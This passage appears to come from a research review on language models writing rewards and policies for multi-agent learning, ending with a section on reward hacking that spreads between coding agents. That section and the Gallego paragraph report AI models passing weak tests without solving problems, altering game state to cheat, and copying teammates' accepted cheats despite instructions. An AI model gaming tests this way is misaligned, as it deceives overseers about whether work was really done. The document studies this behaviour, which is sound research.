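| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Model with tools and measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The measurements helped most in Forced Coordination, where they raised the score by about 50 points over tools alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, the model without them found the worthless-soup problem anyway, and the difference was small. The lead over the hand-written reward in Forced Coordination is less certain, because its 95% interval runs from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, the Eureka-style reward scored nearly as high, at 163.1 against 168.0. Each method had only one search per task, so a lucky search could account for some of the differences.

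### Worthless soup and missing credit

In 150 test episodes of Forced Coordination, agents trained on the built-in shaping delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion. Urgun and Gungor describe this as exploiting the pickup bonus. A one-onion soup earns the cook 3 + 5 = 8 points, and a proper one earns 9 + 5 + 10 = 24. Three onions therefore earn the cook 24 points either way, but one-onion soups earn the first points sooner.

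However, these agents delivered only about 2.7 soups per episode, which earned the cook roughly 22 points. Agents trained on the best reward delivered about 4.4 proper soups, which would have earned the cook about 105 points under the built-in shaping, and the supplier would have earned more too. The agents therefore served worthless soup mainly because training got stuck on a lower-scoring strategy, although the misplaced bonus helped cause this.

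Removing the bonus wasn't enough, as the development runs show.

| Reward | Gap for picking up a worthless soup | Task score | Worthless soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for worthless soup | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Gap corrected and supplier credited for proper soup | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

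With penalties alone, the chefs stopped making worthless soup but didn't learn to make proper soup. They learned to cooperate once the supplier also received credit when the cook used its ingredients.

Two further comparisons changed only who received the credit. The hand-written reward, which shares the built-in shaping between the chefs, scored 65.6. The same shaping scored 0.4 when only the acting chef received it. In the best reward, each ingredient placed in a pot gave 4.5 points to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook cut the score by 67.7 points, to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

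The supplier still received half of every delivery reward, so it would have gained by supplying onions, and its behavior was not free riding despite the resemblance. Without credit for the earlier steps, it had little to learn from until the pair could complete a soup. The result applies to learners that keep each agent's reward separate, because a method that trains on the team's total can't distinguish the two ways of dividing it.

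### One reward for several scenarios

A reward that works in one Overcooked kitchen may fail in another. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol develop one reward for Overcooked and another for SMAX, a fast re-creation of the StarCraft battles. The model developed each reward on three scenarios. Urgun then froze the reward and used it to train new agents on two scenarios withheld from the model. During development, the model chose its own evidence, reading code and recordings of play, writing analyses and requesting trial training runs.

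On the two new kitchens, task scores were 58.2% and 52.5% higher than with the built-in reward. The battles also included two other model-written rewards. For one, the model received standard reports on training, and for the other, it revised the best earlier reward in the style of Eureka.

| Reward | Win rate, 10 against 11 | Win rate, random teams of 10 | Mean | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
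| Built-in | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% | – |
| Eureka-style | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 155 |

GARDEN had a mean win rate of 89.9%, compared with 84.2% and 79.2% for the alternatives, but it made more than eight times as many model calls. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing evidence freely from the benefit of making more calls. Urgun also ran only one search per method and had looked at one of the two test battles in pilot studies.

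Agents trained on one draft reward function from the search won only 22 of 256 battles. The language model examined recordings of their play and found that units were missing chances to fire. It then removed the penalties for individual units' deaths and revised the terms for attacking and evading. Agents trained on the new version won 238 battles.

*GARDEN* and the incentive study both use only cooperative tasks, so applying their results to mixed games is an inference. The diagnostic program could probably be adapted, for instance to compare what predators in tag earn for keeping hold of a prey with what they earn for a new catch. Choosing the best reward would be harder because the predators' score also rises when the prey trains badly, whereas a delivery count or a win rate against a scripted enemy is a stable score.

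Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, used a language model to write rewards for two cooperative particle environments, along with a function that added information to each agent's observations. In cooperative navigation, these changes raised the share of landmarks that MAPPO agents covered from 24.0% to 74.7%. The added observations account for this gain, because agents that had them with the original reward also reached 74.7%, while agents that had only the new reward reached 32.0%.

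The reward that Wei and colleagues published for the other game creates a conflict of interest between the agents. Each agent guides its partner to a landmark, and the individual part of its reward includes 3 points per step for staying near the partner and a penalty of 2 for being far away. Suppose both agents are on their own landmarks, 1 unit apart. If one leaves to join its partner, it gains 5 points per step and the partner loses 17. This could encourage agents to leave their landmarks if the learning algorithm kept their individual rewards separate. The test used VDN, which trains on a team reward that drops by 12 points per step for the same move. Its agents reached 83% coverage.

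*LLM-ALSO* (2026) adds a safeguard to this kind of search. One model diagnoses problems during training, another proposes new reward shaping, and the system tests each proposal on a separate branch before using it in the main run. It too addresses only cooperative tasks.

### Policies written as code

A language model can also play a game itself, either by choosing moves during play or by writing a program that chooses them. It can read the scoring rule as text instead of learning it through rewards. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a model writes policies for capture-the-flag matches between teams, and its prompt includes the rule that teams are ranked by total captures, not wins. Under that rule, a team that loses 5–6 ranks above one that wins 1–0, so neglecting defence to score more would be a legitimate strategy.

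In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write policies for two mixed games. In Gathering, ten agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals from play. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point when it cleans, but everyone benefits, so each agent does better if others do the cleaning.

The model revised its program after each test, up to three times. In one condition, it received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received efficiency (the group's reward per step), equality, how late in the episode agents were still collecting apples, and how many agents remained in play. In both conditions, it was instructed to maximise reward.

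| Game and model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 | 3.53 |

Gallego explains the larger gain in Cleanup by noting that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same average reward. The other measures distinguish the two cases, because having too few cleaners leaves fewer apples for later, while having too many leaves the cleaners much worse off than the collectors. When given all the measures, the model wrote programs that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. When given only the reward, it gave fixed cleaning jobs to particular agents. However, each condition had only three runs, and the ranges of results in Cleanup overlap.

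All ten agents also run the same program. An agent can leave the cleaning to others only if the program gives it that role, so the model is writing a plan for the whole group. Agents that learned or wrote their policies separately would still have a reason to free-ride.

In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat. The programs could access the game's internal state, and the model wrote five that altered it. The best raised the cheating agent's reward to 59 times its normal level. These are environment exploits, and giving the programs a read-only copy of the state would block them. The extra measures would not have exposed all of them, since in Cleanup one exploit produced higher efficiency than any honest policy. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs, which asked the model only for good policies.

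### Exploits that spread by example

Language-model agents often read one another's work, so an exploit that one agent learned through reward can spread to agents that never trained on that reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write code that passed weak automated tests, and the models learned to pass without solving the problems. The researchers then showed these models' programs to other models working on different tasks. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

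After seeing ten programs from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks 84.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5% and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise its code, it used a hack in up to about a quarter of cases. Hacks also spread through written plans when one of the small models wrote the plan and another model wrote the code.

To model how hacks pass along a chain of agents, Hu and colleagues suppose that each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it. If a small fraction x of these are hacks, the chance of seeing one is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent copies a single hack it sees, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it sees none. The next agent's passing programs then contain hacks in a proportion of about

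(kθ/u) × x

so hacks spread when kθ/u is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.625 if agents pass 80% of the time, but 2 if they pass only 25% of the time. Hard tasks favour hacks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. In one chain on hard tasks, hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro became more common after the original model had left, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

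An exploit can also bring more work to the agent that uses it. Some coordinating models gave tasks to the hacking agent more often than to a version of it that did not hack. Having a separate model review each submission blocked most hacks, but the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Agents can copy a teammate's cheat even when none of them learned it through reward during the experiment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each programming problem included a faulty test that every correct solution failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments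 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

A reinforcement learner has to try an exploit, receive the reward and adjust its policy over many repetitions, as the box-riding seekers did in hide-and-seek. Vaid's agents didn't train during the experiments, but a single accepted example could change what they did next. This effect was less lasting than learning by reward. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

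An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both how to pass the test and that the system allows the cheat. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, which suggests that permission matters. Yet in one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated, probably because the method itself was useful to them. In the Capture the Flag population, by contrast, agents copied only from stronger ones, so an exploit could spread only if it helped them win matches.

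Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating on one problem, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated despite warnings if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it carried no label. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop other agents from copying them.
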